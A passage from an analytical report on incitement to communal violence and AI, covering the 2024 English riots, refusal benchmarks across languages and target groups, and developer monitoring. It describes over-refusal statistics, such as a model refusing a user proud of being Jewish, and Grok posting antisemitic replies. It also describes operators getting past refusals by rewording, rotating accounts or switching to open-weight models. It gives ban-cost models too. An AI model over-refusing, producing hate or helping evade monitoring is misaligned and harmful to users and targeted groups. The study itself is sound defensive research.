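| Liverpool, Friday 2 August | A small turnout, which police and counter-protesters outnumbered |
| Liverpool, Saturday 3 August | A large group from an earlier demonstration headed for the mosque, fought police and burned a library |
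| 39 places, 7 August | No significant far-right turnout at any of them |

The size of his audience doesn't explain the difference. Southport Wake Up gained over 13,000 subscribers in the week after the killings, so he had far more followers when he published the list than when he called the first demonstration. The list was probably his most successful piece of publicity. Frightened people shared it on WhatsApp, so it spread well beyond his subscribers, and some schools and businesses closed early.

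The difference was whether people thought it was safe to come and expected others to be there. On 30 July the killings were a day old and a crowd was likely. On the Saturday in Liverpool, a crowd had already formed in the city centre, and McIntyre's post at most gave it a destination. By 7 August the courts were acting quickly and opponents were preparing to defend the places on the list. Some on the far right also suspected that the list, whose origin was unknown, was a police trap.

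A call to violence can also bring out the group it targets. On 5 August Ehsan Hussain, himself Pakistani, joined the Southport Wake Up chat under an English-sounding name and urged its nearly 12,500 members to attack two largely Muslim areas of Birmingham. The Jersey Evening Post's *Chef who used fake name to send ‘vile’ racist messages on Telegram* reports that there was disorder in both areas hours later, and that people attacked a pub and a passing coach. Groups of mostly Muslim men had come out to meet a far-right march that never arrived. Other rumours of a march were circulating, so Hussain's messages can't fully explain the disorder. But they show that a persona meant to look like an enemy doesn't need anyone's trust.

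### Who organised and who took part

In *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*, the police inspectorate HMICFRS reported no conclusive evidence that any particular group or network had planned and coordinated the riots. It based this on more than 210 interviews and over 700 documents. Most participants lived locally. The inspectors thought that disaffected individuals, influencers or groups had done most of the inciting, and that the disorder was mainly unrelated to their ideology or political views.

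The last finding is hard to reconcile with some of the people involved. HOPE not hate's *The Far Right and the Riots Pt II* (2024) looked at the hotel near Rotherham where rioters attempted arson while residents were trapped inside. Far-right activists had protested there in February 2023. The group linked that protest to six people convicted after the weekend of the riot, including one who threw a fire extinguisher, fence panels and a chair at police.

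Six people are a small part of a mob, and HOPE not hate looks for this kind of link, so the finding doesn't contradict the inspectors on who most of the rioters were. But six people could still matter if their thresholds were low. Someone who has been to the place before, knows others who will come and is willing to throw the first chair has a threshold close to zero, and curious or angry neighbours can gather around such people. The Children's Commissioner for England interviewed children charged over the riots and found that many had joined on impulse, out of curiosity or hostility to the police.

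McIntyre's role is open to a similar dispute. ITV News' *Ormskirk man jailed for encouraging violent disorder on social media* (2025) attributes the description of his channel as a "catalyst" to HOPE not hate, which had found him and had reason to stress his importance. Southport might have had a riot that evening without him, but somebody had to name a street and a time, and he seems to have been the first to do so.

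### Mobile phones and organised violence in Africa

Mobile phones made organising easier long before AI agents did, so their effect on violence gives some idea of what to expect from agents. In *Technology and Collective Action* (2013), the political scientists Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide and compared phone coverage with organised violence in 2008. Violence was more likely in squares with coverage, even after they adjusted for factors such as population and wealth. They argued that phones help armed groups coordinate and keep track of their members.

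Pierskalla and Hollenbach's data came largely from news reports, and journalists hear about more attacks in places where witnesses have phones. In 2016, Nils Weidmann compared media reports with military records from Afghanistan and showed that this reporting bias was a problem there. Pierskalla and Hollenbach replied that their result held after correcting for the bias. It is plausible that phone coverage moderately increased violence in Africa, although better coverage was associated with less violence in parts of Myanmar and in Iraq.

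Groups that already had members, leaders and weapons carried out most of the African violence. Phones saved them travel and time. Their violence is weaker evidence about strangers trying to raise a mob, because strangers' main difficulty is finding people who will come.

### What an AI agent could take over

Nobody appears to have documented a case of an AI agent organising communal violence. An agent is a language model that can use tools to carry out a series of steps. It could certainly do the administrative work, such as answering questions overnight and reminding people when to gather.

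For a single riot this would save very little work. McIntyre did the same work alone, unpaid, in the hours around his shifts. The saving would grow with the number of places and languages, because each needs its own messages and somebody to answer in the local dialect. His list carried the same message for 39 places. An organiser with agents could address every town separately, and if people there took the personas for neighbours, some might expect a crowd and turn up. This possibility, which combines the swarm argument with the threshold model, is the most worrying, but no one has tested it on real people.

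Trust would be the main obstacle. People suspected that McIntyre's list was a police trap, and they would be even more suspicious of an organiser nobody had met, particularly once they knew that AI agents could pose as organisers. People who risk prison want someone they know to vouch for the plan. In India's large riots, local criminal networks gathered the people, and in Myanmar the Buddhist nationalists of Ma Ba Tha had branches in the townships. Leaders of such groups could save some time by using an agent for secretarial work, but they could already bring people out.

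Threats and false alarms need much less trust. Hussain posed as an enemy, and McIntyre's list frightened towns where no rioters came. Agents could produce such warnings for both communities at once, in both languages, and frightened people would pass them on without being paid. Police in England already struggled with the speed and volume of posts, according to HMICFRS, and more false calls would make it harder for them to tell which to prepare for. People who gather to defend against an imaginary attack also pose the same risks as any other crowd.

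Rioters in England had no trouble getting weapons because they used what they found in the street. Weapons matter more for mass killing, which usually takes either guns or large numbers of men with blades, as well as vehicles for transport. An AI agent might help with purchases or transport, but people would still have to hand over the weapons and carry them.

The authorities' attitude may matter more than any of this. English police lost control in several places, and about 300 officers were injured. But police had arrested at least 1,590 people by January 2025, and the early prison sentences seem to have deterred others within days. Governments, unlike an agent, can promise rioters that the police will stay away, and some also control the means of spreading a call. In Uganda, Facebook suspended government-linked accounts for coordinated deception around the 2021 election, and the country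 then lost access to the site, according to the Africa study by Schroeder and colleagues.

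## What models refuse to write

When a model refuses a request, it makes incitement harder only for people who need the model, such as outsiders who don't know the local language. In tests, the better models refuse nearly all undisguised requests for hateful text in English. Weaker models vary widely, and many are much worse at refusing in African languages. Test requests also tend to target broad groups, such as Ethiopians or Muslims, while the victims of communal violence often belong to smaller ones, such as Tigrayans or the Rohingya.

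### How developers train and test refusals

A model that has only learned to predict text will often continue a hateful passage as readily as any other. To teach it to refuse, developers train it further on requests paired with suitable answers. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) did this with small models for African languages, pairing each harmful request with a refusal and each harmless one with a helpful answer. Both kinds of request came from the same local scenarios, so a model couldn't do well by refusing everything on a sensitive subject. For example, a scenario about fake charities for refugees in eastern Congo produced both a request for a fraudulent email and a question about how to register a real charity.

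The training used one pass through 46,306 examples to make the paired answers more likely. For one model, AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, it raised the score for handling harmful and harmless requests in African languages from 50.5 to 73.9 out of 100, but lowered the score for understanding the local culture from 58.2 to 47.8.

Large developers also have people or other models compare answers, then train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. Some add a guard model, a separate system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classes as unsafe.

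To test refusals, researchers collect harmful and harmless requests, record the model's answers and have a judge label each one. The judge is usually another language model. The labels give two error rates:

- Harmful compliance rate = harmful requests that got an unsafe answer ÷ all harmful requests.
- Over-refusal rate = harmless requests that the model refused ÷ all harmless requests.

Researchers need both measures, because a model that refused everything would have a harmful compliance rate of zero. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports both for 21 open-weight models, based on more than 7.1 million answers to four sets of English prompts. The table gives results for five small models on OR-Bench, a prompt set that covers many kinds of harm besides hate.

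| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests met |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of complying with harmful ones was close to zero (−0.03). Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still complied with more than a tenth of the harmful ones, while Qwen had low rates of both. Developers can therefore reduce harmful answers without making a model useless for ordinary questions about politics or religion. But an inciter can choose the most compliant model that writes well enough, so good results for most models offer limited protection.

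The results also depend heavily on the prompts. DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with almost 30 per cent of OR-Bench's harmful requests, but on ToxiGen, a prompt set about hatred of particular groups, its highest rate for any group was 0.59 per cent.

The models used to judge answers are another source of error. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different model families, which largely agreed on which answers were refusals but often disagreed on which were harmful. Harmfulness matters more for incitement. A judge may also fail to return a judgment. Azime and colleagues tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as a judge, and 71 per cent of its judgments on harmful prompts in African languages failed or were blocked, compared with 63 per cent for harmful prompts in English. They chose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead because it almost never declined.

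Most of these tests use plain requests. Users can sometimes get around a refusal by disguising their purpose, so the results probably overstate how well models resist a determined person.

### How an average hides a weak spot

Suppose a company tests a model with 1,000 harmful requests in three languages. The numbers here are invented.

| Language | Harmful requests | Requests met | Harmful compliance rate |
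|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Hindi | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Tigrinya | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Total | 1,000 | 23 | 2.3% |

The company could truthfully report that its model refused 97.7 per cent of harmful requests, although it complied with half of those in Tigrinya. Someone trying to incite violence in Tigray only cares about the Tigrinya figure. An overall rate can also hide failures for particular target groups if a test has hundreds of prompts about Jews or Muslims and few or none about Tigrayans.

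Reporting each language separately helps only if each language has enough prompts. With 10 of 20 requests met, the model's true compliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. Even if the model had refused all 20, that rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent.

AI companies publish their own refusal results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These reports have often given one score for a broad category such as hate or violent extremism. A model that scores 99 per cent did well on the requests in the test, but readers can infer very little about whether it would refuse to write a call to attack a particular minority in a particular town, unless the company also reports which groups and languages the test covered.

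### Which groups models protect

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) tests whether models refuse equally for different targets. Khorramrouz and Levy took 800 requests for demeaning text, such as a blog post arguing that a group doesn't deserve an education, and made 41 versions of each that differed only in the group named. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and tested Gemini with its adjustable safety filter both off and on. They counted an answer as a partial refusal if it complied but added a disclaimer.

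All the models protected some groups more than others:

- Among religions, they refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Refusals were also relatively rare for Christians and atheists.
- Among nationalities, Mexicans were always among the three groups with the most refusals. Americans, Canadians and the French had some of the fewest.
- Transgender men and women had more refusals than other men and women, except in GPT-4o, where the differences between genders were not statistically significant.

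Ethiopians were among the nationalities with the most refusals in Llama and Gemini, as were Indians in Gemini. This is weak evidence that the models would refuse to write incitement in Ethiopia or India, where it has been a serious problem. In Ethiopia's war, the attackers and victims were often both Ethiopian. A model could refuse to insult Ethiopians and still write that Tigrayans living in Bahir Dar are spies. The 41 groups did not include any Ethiopian ethnic group, the Rohingya or the Druze. Training data probably contains far fewer examples of hatred towards these groups, so models may be worse at recognising it, especially when it uses a local nickname.

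The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may treat groups more equally. The requests mostly concerned stereotypes and discrimination, and a model's willingness to write an unfair joke about the French doesn't mean it would write a call to attack them.

Strong protection can harm the groups it covers when models refuse harmless prompts about them. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3 per cent of harmless ToxiGen prompts that mentioned Jews and 11.5 per cent of those that mentioned Latinos. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who said they were proud of being Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory. Yet Llama-3.1-8B also gave harmful answers slightly more often about Jews (0.19 per cent) than about Muslims (0.04 per cent). High over-refusal and a relatively high rate of harmful answers for the same group suggest that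 the model was reacting partly to the group's name and not to what the prompt asked for, though the differences in harmful answers were tiny compared with those in over-refusal.

Weaker models had larger gaps. Airavata gave harmful answers to 9 per cent of the hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in any of the 21 models.

Audits of bias can miss unequal refusal because many discard refusals before scoring the rest. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about everyday situations, such as renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a mental health condition. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The other two models refused none. When the researchers gave the refusals to seven tools that measure bias, none detected the gap. Some rated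 the model as less biased against North Koreans once the refusals were included, because a polite refusal contains no offensive words.

Small technical choices can also change the result. In a second set of prompts, Llama refused North Korean prompts 1.76 times as often as American ones. The researchers' original search for phrases such as "I can't" gave a ratio of 1.15 because it missed 20 refusals that used a curly apostrophe. Automated counts of refusals therefore need checking by hand, which is harder in languages that few of the researchers can read.

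### Refusals in Amharic and other African languages

Developers do most of their refusal training in English, and the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) concludes that this training doesn't transfer reliably to other languages.

AfriGuard is the most useful test for Ethiopia because it includes Amharic and Oromo, along with eight other African languages. Azime and colleagues used a model to write scenarios set in particular countries, then two harmful and two harmless prompts for each. Native speakers reviewed the machine translations. Each language has about 2,000 prompts. The hate category includes ethnic attacks. The judge scored answers for language quality and for safety, which means declining harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. The table gives average scores out of 100 for four of the ten models.

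| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The best model was almost as safe in African languages as in English, so weak protection in these languages isn't inevitable. The other three scored between 5 and 44 points lower in African languages than in English. Gemma and Llama, the two open-weight models, had the largest drops.

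The safety score falls when a model complies with a harmful request and also when it refuses a harmless one, so Gemini's score of 82.7 doesn't mean that it complied with 17 per cent of the harmful requests. The averages combine ten languages and ten kinds of harm, so they could hide a weakness in, say, ethnic hatred in Oromo. The judge and the top model both come from OpenAI, and this might raise that model's score a little. But human reviewers who checked samples in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba agreed with at least 87 per cent of the judge's labels.

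Llama 3.1 8B scored only 8.4 for language quality, so much of what it wrote in these languages would have been useless as propaganda. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with a harmful request because their answer was garbled or incomplete, which a careless test would count as a refusal.

Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in and around Nigeria, is an extreme example. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested a model with 500 harmful prompts in Hausa before giving it any safety training in the language. The model appeared to refuse all of them, but it mostly couldn't write Hausa well enough to help anyone. A judge rated 96 per cent of the refusals as low quality, and the model was also unhelpful with 74 per cent of harmless prompts.

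Poor fluency protects people because an inciter can't use gibberish, but that protection disappears as developers improve a model's Hausa or Amharic. Unless they also add refusal training in the same language, the model could become more dangerous, even though they meant only to serve more users.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the cause inside small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe ones. They call the difference, r(English), the refusal direction. They calculated r(Amharic) in the same way and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

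retained share = r(English) · r(Amharic) / r(English) · r(English) × 100

The dots stand for multiplying two lists item by item and adding up the results. A share of 100 per cent would mean that harmful Amharic prompts moved the model as far along the English direction as harmful English ones did. For directly translated Amharic prompts, the share was 2 per cent in a Mistral model, −1 per cent in a Qwen model and −7 per cent in a Llama model. The negative shares mean slight moves in the opposite direction. Most other combinations of language and model were also below 10 per cent, but Swahili in Llama was at 27 per cent.

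These results help explain why training in English may fail to carry over, but they don't show how often the models would comply. The researchers measured the models' internal signals, not their answers, and the difference between harmful and safe prompts may reflect things other than refusal. A model could also recognise harm in Amharic through another internal route.

No published refusal test appears to cover Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray. For Burmese, the broad benchmark by Aung and colleagues includes a hate speech detection task, but a model that recognises hate speech may still write it when asked. Airavata, which had the worst over-refusal in the table of five models, was built for Hindi, but the audit tested it in English, so its results don't show how it would respond to a request for anti-Muslim rumours in Hindi.

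### Grok in July 2025

A model's refusals also depend on the instructions a company gives it after training. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies to users on X. It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". These replies went straight to a public audience, without anyone having to copy them from a private chat and post them.

xAI deleted many of the posts and apologised on 12 July. It blamed new instructions that had been active for about 16 hours, and said the underlying language model was not at fault. The instructions told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, so it repeated the views of extremist users. xAI said it had removed them and restructured the system to prevent further abuse. It also deleted a line from Grok's published instructions that had encouraged politically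 incorrect claims. A few days later it had to correct a newer version, Grok 4, which searched the web when users asked for its surname and found jokes about "MechaHitler".

The company's own explanation is incomplete, because a model with stronger refusal training might not have matched an extremist's tone even when asked to. But the timing suggests that a few sentences of instructions can greatly weaken a model's refusals within hours. The results of a refusal test apply only to the instructions used in the test, so a company that changes them needs to test the model again.

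### Requests that look harmless

Most refusal tests use requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. An inciter may want something in between.

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, tested such requests for election disinformation. The researchers wrote 2,200 prompts asking for news stories, profiles for fake accounts, posts and supportive replies for a campaign in the UK. Half the prompts concerned false information about voting, and most of the rest concerned claims about members of parliament. Another 50 prompts were ordinary questions about elections. The researchers did not try to get round refusals.

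Most of the 13 models, released between 2019 and 2024, complied with the prompts. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro openly refused more than 10 per cent of the prompts in any part of the test. Overall, the models refused 12.4 per cent of the prompts about politicians and 6.8 per cent of those about voting. The models that refused harmful prompts generally also refused some ordinary questions.

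Williams and colleagues point out that much of this material looks innocent by itself. A short profile of a conservative resident of a British town could belong to a real person, a character in a novel or a fake account. A model can't refuse all such requests without becoming useless, and it may have no way to determine what the user will do with the text. The low refusal rates are therefore partly due to the test's design, not only to weak training. The models tested are also all old by now.

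The three models that refused most often did so more when the prompt asked for a right-wing voice than a left-wing one. They also refused more when the target was a woman rather than a man, or a Labour politician rather than a Conservative. In a communal conflict, a similar imbalance could lead a model to write incitement for one side and refuse the other. People who noticed even a small difference might see it as proof that the company behind the model had taken a side.

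Political essays raise a similar problem. One-sided essays are a normal part of politics, and students write them for debates. The Indian news site The Wire published an informal test in which the lawyer Ashish Khetan asked ChatGPT to defend cow vigilantes, Hindus who attack people they suspect of smuggling or slaughtering cows. Their victims are often Muslims. ChatGPT wrote the essay, ended it with a sentence against violence, and removed that sentence when asked. Khetan didn't name the model version and made only a few requests, so the test can't show what current models would do. One possible line is between an essay on why Hindus want to protect cows, which is ordinary advocacy, and one that justifies killing suspected smugglers, which condones violence against people. The essay ChatGPT wrote fell between the two because it presented violence as an understandable last resort.

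Fiction and history are difficult because good work on atrocities often has to include what the perpetrators said. A novelist writing about Rwanda may need a convincing radio presenter who calls for murder, and a history teacher may want pupils to understand why listeners believed such presenters. A model that refuses both requests fails people with good reasons to ask, but if it writes a full broadcast, someone can copy it and change the names. It could instead write the scene through a listener's reactions, or explain how a broadcast worked without producing a new one. These alternatives would satisfy most teachers but perhaps not every novelist.

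The hardest requests are for material that is dangerous only when combined with other material or used at a certain moment. The posts about Meareg Amare in Ethiopia, for example, named his university department, which was public information, and people ask for help with addresses every day. Someone who asks a model to translate a warning that armed men are coming may be trying to save their neighbours or to start a panic, and the text could be identical in both cases. A model can't determine from the request alone whether the warning is true, and refusing to translate a true one could lead to deaths.

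Hateful material can also avoid obvious signs of hate. CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism online, examined 307 AI-made posts it had found on social media between January 2025 and February 2026 (*AI-Generated Antisemitism*, 2026). Many used stereotypes, jokes or code words. Some imitated trailers for children's films or were labelled as satire. About a third praised, justified or called for violence against Jews.

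CyberWell couldn't count the requests that AI tools had turned down, so its findings don't measure how often the tools refuse. They do show that people managed to make a lot of this material, mostly as video, images and songs. Social media companies had removed 87 per cent of the posts that openly supported violence, but CyberWell's totals imply that they had removed only about 52 per cent of the rest. Much of what stayed online was coded, which suggests that coded posts are harder to recognise. A filter inside an AI tool would probably struggle with them too.

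These findings seem to conflict with the study by Khorramrouz and Levy, in which models refused most often when the targets were Jews or Muslims. But that study used open requests for text, while CyberWell looked mainly at video and other media, much of it coded. CyberWell also searched for antisemitic content by keyword, so it was bound to find cases where safeguards had failed. It argues that AI companies' policies are too vague because they ban "hate speech" without explaining which groups they protect or what coded hatred looks like.

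### Defining incitement for a test

A test of incitement needs a definition that different judges will apply in the same way. Existing definitions of hate speech are a poor starting point because they differ. *xList-Hate* (2026) compares several, including those of the United Nations and UNESCO, and replaces a single yes-or-no label with a checklist of separate questions, such as whether a text uses slurs and whether it incites or endorses violence. Someone who cares mainly about violence can then look at the answers about it without counting every insult.

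*Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes a simpler scheme from a government agency in Singapore. The scheme separates discriminatory speech, such as insulting stereotypes, from explicit calls for violence and language that praises or justifies violence. This distinction is useful, but a false warning of an attack might fit neither category, because it doesn't have to contain a stereotype or a call for violence.

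Benesch's dangerous speech framework covers false warnings, and Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) show in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* how a test could use part of it. They had OpenAI's o3 model turn the idea of "hate-based rhetoric" into a detailed specification made up of patterns, which are sentences with blanks. One pattern is roughly "text that refers to [target group] and expresses [type of hate] towards it". Each blank has a list of permitted values with definitions, such as religion or ethnicity for the group, and slurs or dehumanization for the type of hate. Each pattern also cites the theory that justifies it, and one of them cites dangerous speech. A judge can record which patterns a model's answer matches.

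A pattern for the claim that another group is about to attack might have blanks for the accused group, the threat and the people supposedly in danger. Judges could use it to identify the claim even in a calm text with no insults. Honest news reports of a real threat would also match the pattern, so the test would need to include examples of them, labelled as harmless.

One expert on hateful content, who was also a co-author, compared two specifications written by the AI with one that the researchers had derived from an earlier academic paper. The expert gave all three the lowest score for clarity, 1 out of 5. One specification defined a target group by a list of characteristics but left some of them out of the permitted values. A list of supposedly inferior traits included low intelligence and disease but had no place for claims about physical inferiority.

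The choice of definition also affected the results. Agarwal and colleagues labelled the same texts under each definition and found that knowing the labels from one removed only 35 to 51 per cent of the uncertainty about the labels from another. Two companies that both report a refusal rate for hateful text could therefore be measuring noticeably different things.

A more basic difficulty is that a pattern describes only the message, while the dangerous speech framework also includes elements outside the text, such as the speaker and the audience. A test could supply these by giving the model the same request in different circumstances. In one version, a student wants a paragraph on rumours before a past riot. In another, the user says that a child died in the town this morning and that the paragraph is for a neighbourhood group tonight. A good model would treat the two requests differently,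 and the test could count how often a model does so.

AfriGuard partly does this because its prompts come from real tensions in particular countries. But its annotators had to put each prompt in a single category. They could label a request for a false rumour about an ethnic group as hate, political manipulation or violence, depending on which seemed most obvious to them. A model could therefore score well on hate while failing on incitement that the annotators had put in another category.

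## Monitoring, platform limits and law

A refusal applies to one request, and a user can often rephrase it. A company that runs its own model can also monitor an account's requests over days or weeks and ban the account. Musser estimates that frequent bans could make AI propaganda as expensive as human writing, unless propagandists can switch to an open-weight model of similar quality. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public commercial one. Much of the work of limiting incitement therefore falls to social media platforms and the courts, which can act on a post whichever model wrote it.

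### The cost of getting banned

Musser extended the cost model for writing posts to include monitoring. Let λ be the chance that any one draft leads the company to detect the misuse, and P the cost of each detection to the propagandist. Monitoring then adds Pλ, on average, to the cost of each draft. Since unusable drafts can also give an operation away, a usable post costs:

(w / (αL) + c + Pλ) / p

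The cost of reviewing a draft is w / (αL), the computing cost is c, and the share of drafts that are usable is p. Musser assumed that a banned propagandist needs between half an hour and two hours to open a new account and resume work. At the wages in the model, that makes P about $6.84.

The table applies this to the earlier example of 10,000 posts, which would cost $4,400 with human writers and about $1,100 with an unmonitored model and a reviewer.

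| Chance of detection per draft | Expected bans | Cost of the bans | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | $9 | $1,120 |
| 0.1% | 13 | $90 | $1,200 |
| 1% | 133 | $910 | $2,020 |
| 10% | 1,333 | $9,120 | $10,230 |

A detection rate below 0.1 per cent per draft has very little effect on a propagandist's costs. At some rate between 1 and 10 per cent, bans cancel the savings from using a model, and the propagandist does better with human writers. Musser estimated this rate at 4 per cent, with an interval of 0.9 to 12 per cent, for a model whose drafts are usable 75 per cent of the time.

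That is one ban for every 25 drafts, a high rate for a system that must also avoid banning novelists and journalists. The companies don't publish their detection rates. One operator in Bangladesh, whom Anthropic eventually banned, rotated through 29 accounts while producing at least 3,300 headlines, false stories and image prompts. Even if every change of account had followed a ban, there would have been fewer than one ban for every 100 items.

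Musser's P covers only the working time lost to a ban, but a ban can lead to other losses. The company may warn social media platforms, which can then delete accounts that took months to build. The company could also raise P by requiring proof of identity, but this would shut out honest users without identity documents, such as many Rohingya, to whom Myanmar denies citizenship.

Monitoring is much weaker against a single rumour than against a long campaign. If it catches 4 per cent of drafts, someone who needs only one draft has a 96 per cent chance of escaping notice.

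### Open-weight models as a way around bans

Propagandists who face frequent bans can switch to an open-weight model, which its developer can't monitor, so monitoring can never cost them more than the switch would. In Musser's model, the monitored model remains the cheaper choice only while:

Pλ < (w / (αL) + c) × (p₁ − p₂) / p₂

Here p₁ is the share of usable drafts from the monitored model and p₂ the share from the open-weight one. If the open-weight model is 90% as reliable, the most that monitoring can add to the cost of the 10,000 posts falls from about $3,300 to about $120. For a campaign of 10 million posts, Musser estimated that this maximum would fall from as much as $3.5 million to under $250,000.

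The gap between open-weight and commercial models is now small on general tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the day a public commercial model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, so public tests may overstate how well open-weight models perform.

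Even a ten-month gap hardly matters for short posts in a widely written language, because models could already write those in 2023. It may matter more in Amharic or Oromo. In the AfriGuard tests, two fairly small open-weight models wrote African languages far worse than the best commercial model. Larger open-weight models may do better. Where the open-weight alternative writes badly, p₂ is low and losing access to a commercial model is a real setback.

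One company's refusal may do little to stop a covert campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The plan included sending politicians complaints from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models running on local machines.

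Many propagandists still use monitored models, so monitoring catches some people who could have avoided it. Musser suggests they may care more about ease of use than cost. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators who used ChatGPT even though capable Chinese models were available, and OpenAI couldn't tell why.

### What developers have caught

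OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have banned. Both rate the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (material confined to a single platform) to six. Few of the published cases were mainly about ethnic or religious hatred, but several included it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform aimed at Malaysian voters. Investigators linked it to a technology company in Istanbul. The platform used census data and millions of voter records to target tensions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and it controlled about 1,000 fake accounts on X. When Claude refused a request, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building. Anthropic rated the operation at two and found no sign that it had reached real communities.

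Iranian state bodies used Claude for propaganda that included attacks on the Bahá'í, a persecuted religious minority. One of them ran paid campaigns on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, and Anthropic rated the reach at three. OpenAI gave its lowest rating, one, to a network of likely Chinese origin that wrote antisemitic comments along with much other content. Most of the network's posts drew little or no engagement.

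The case closest to inciting an attack comes from the Central African Republic, where a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write for a radio station. The operator asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator turned to claims from anonymous sources instead. Anthropic rated the operation four, the highest rating among its nine influence cases, because the station broadcast the material daily and local news outlets carried it. As with the posts about Meareg Amare in Ethiopia, the operator could probably have written such an accusation without a model.

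Reach depended mostly on existing audiences. OpenAI found six posts on X that a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had generated from a single prompt. One post got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The same user drafted plans for campaigns in Africa, including the idea of inflaming protests in Madagascar. The most ambitious project had an annual budget of up to $600,000, and the proposals included local agents and large events as well as online work. OpenAI found no sign that any of these plans were carried out on the ground.

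Bans don't always end an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of Stop News, a Russian operation the company had exposed a year earlier. The operation now used a computer-generated newsreader and got about 255,000 views on 50 YouTube videos, though its main X account had 172 followers.

These reports are weak evidence of how common such misuse is. Each company sees only how its own models are used and chooses which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its cases are the most notable rather than typical ones. Some operations reached few people because the company stopped them early. Neither company reports an attack on the people targeted in any of the cases described here.

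### Slowing the spread

Platforms can slow a rumour without deciding whether it is true. In 2018, after the kidnapping rumours and lynchings in India, WhatsApp limited users there to forwarding a message to five chats at a time, and it later extended the limit worldwide. In April 2020 it cut the limit to one chat for messages that people had already forwarded many times. The company said the number of these messages then fell by 70 per cent. This figure measures only forwarding, so it doesn't show whether fewer people were attacked.

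De Freitas Melo and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated forwarding limits with data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The limits delayed the spread of messages considerably but could not stop the most viral ones. A delay may still help when a crowd is forming, since it gives police and local leaders a few more hours to respond.

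Forwarding limits work equally well in every language, and WhatsApp can apply them without reading encrypted messages. They also slow the spread of true warnings. An operator with many accounts and a language model could get around the limits by sending newly worded messages instead of forwarding one, although recipients would still face the limits when forwarding those messages.

Facebook can also show risky posts less often during a crisis. Two studies examined changes to its feed around the 2020 American election, though neither measured violence. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) found that the share of news from untrustworthy sources in American users' feeds fell by about a quarter after the company introduced emergency measures. In an experiment, Guess and colleagues (2023) removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. Those users saw less political news, including less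 from untrustworthy sources, but did not become measurably less polarised.

Emergency moderation measures can hide evidence of atrocities. After the October 2023 attack on Israel, Meta lowered the threshold at which its software removed posts. Its Oversight Board found that Meta had wrongly removed a video of the aftermath of a strike near a Gaza hospital and another of an Israeli woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. Meta restored both videos but excluded them from recommendations, and the board criticised that decision too.

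### Internet shutdowns

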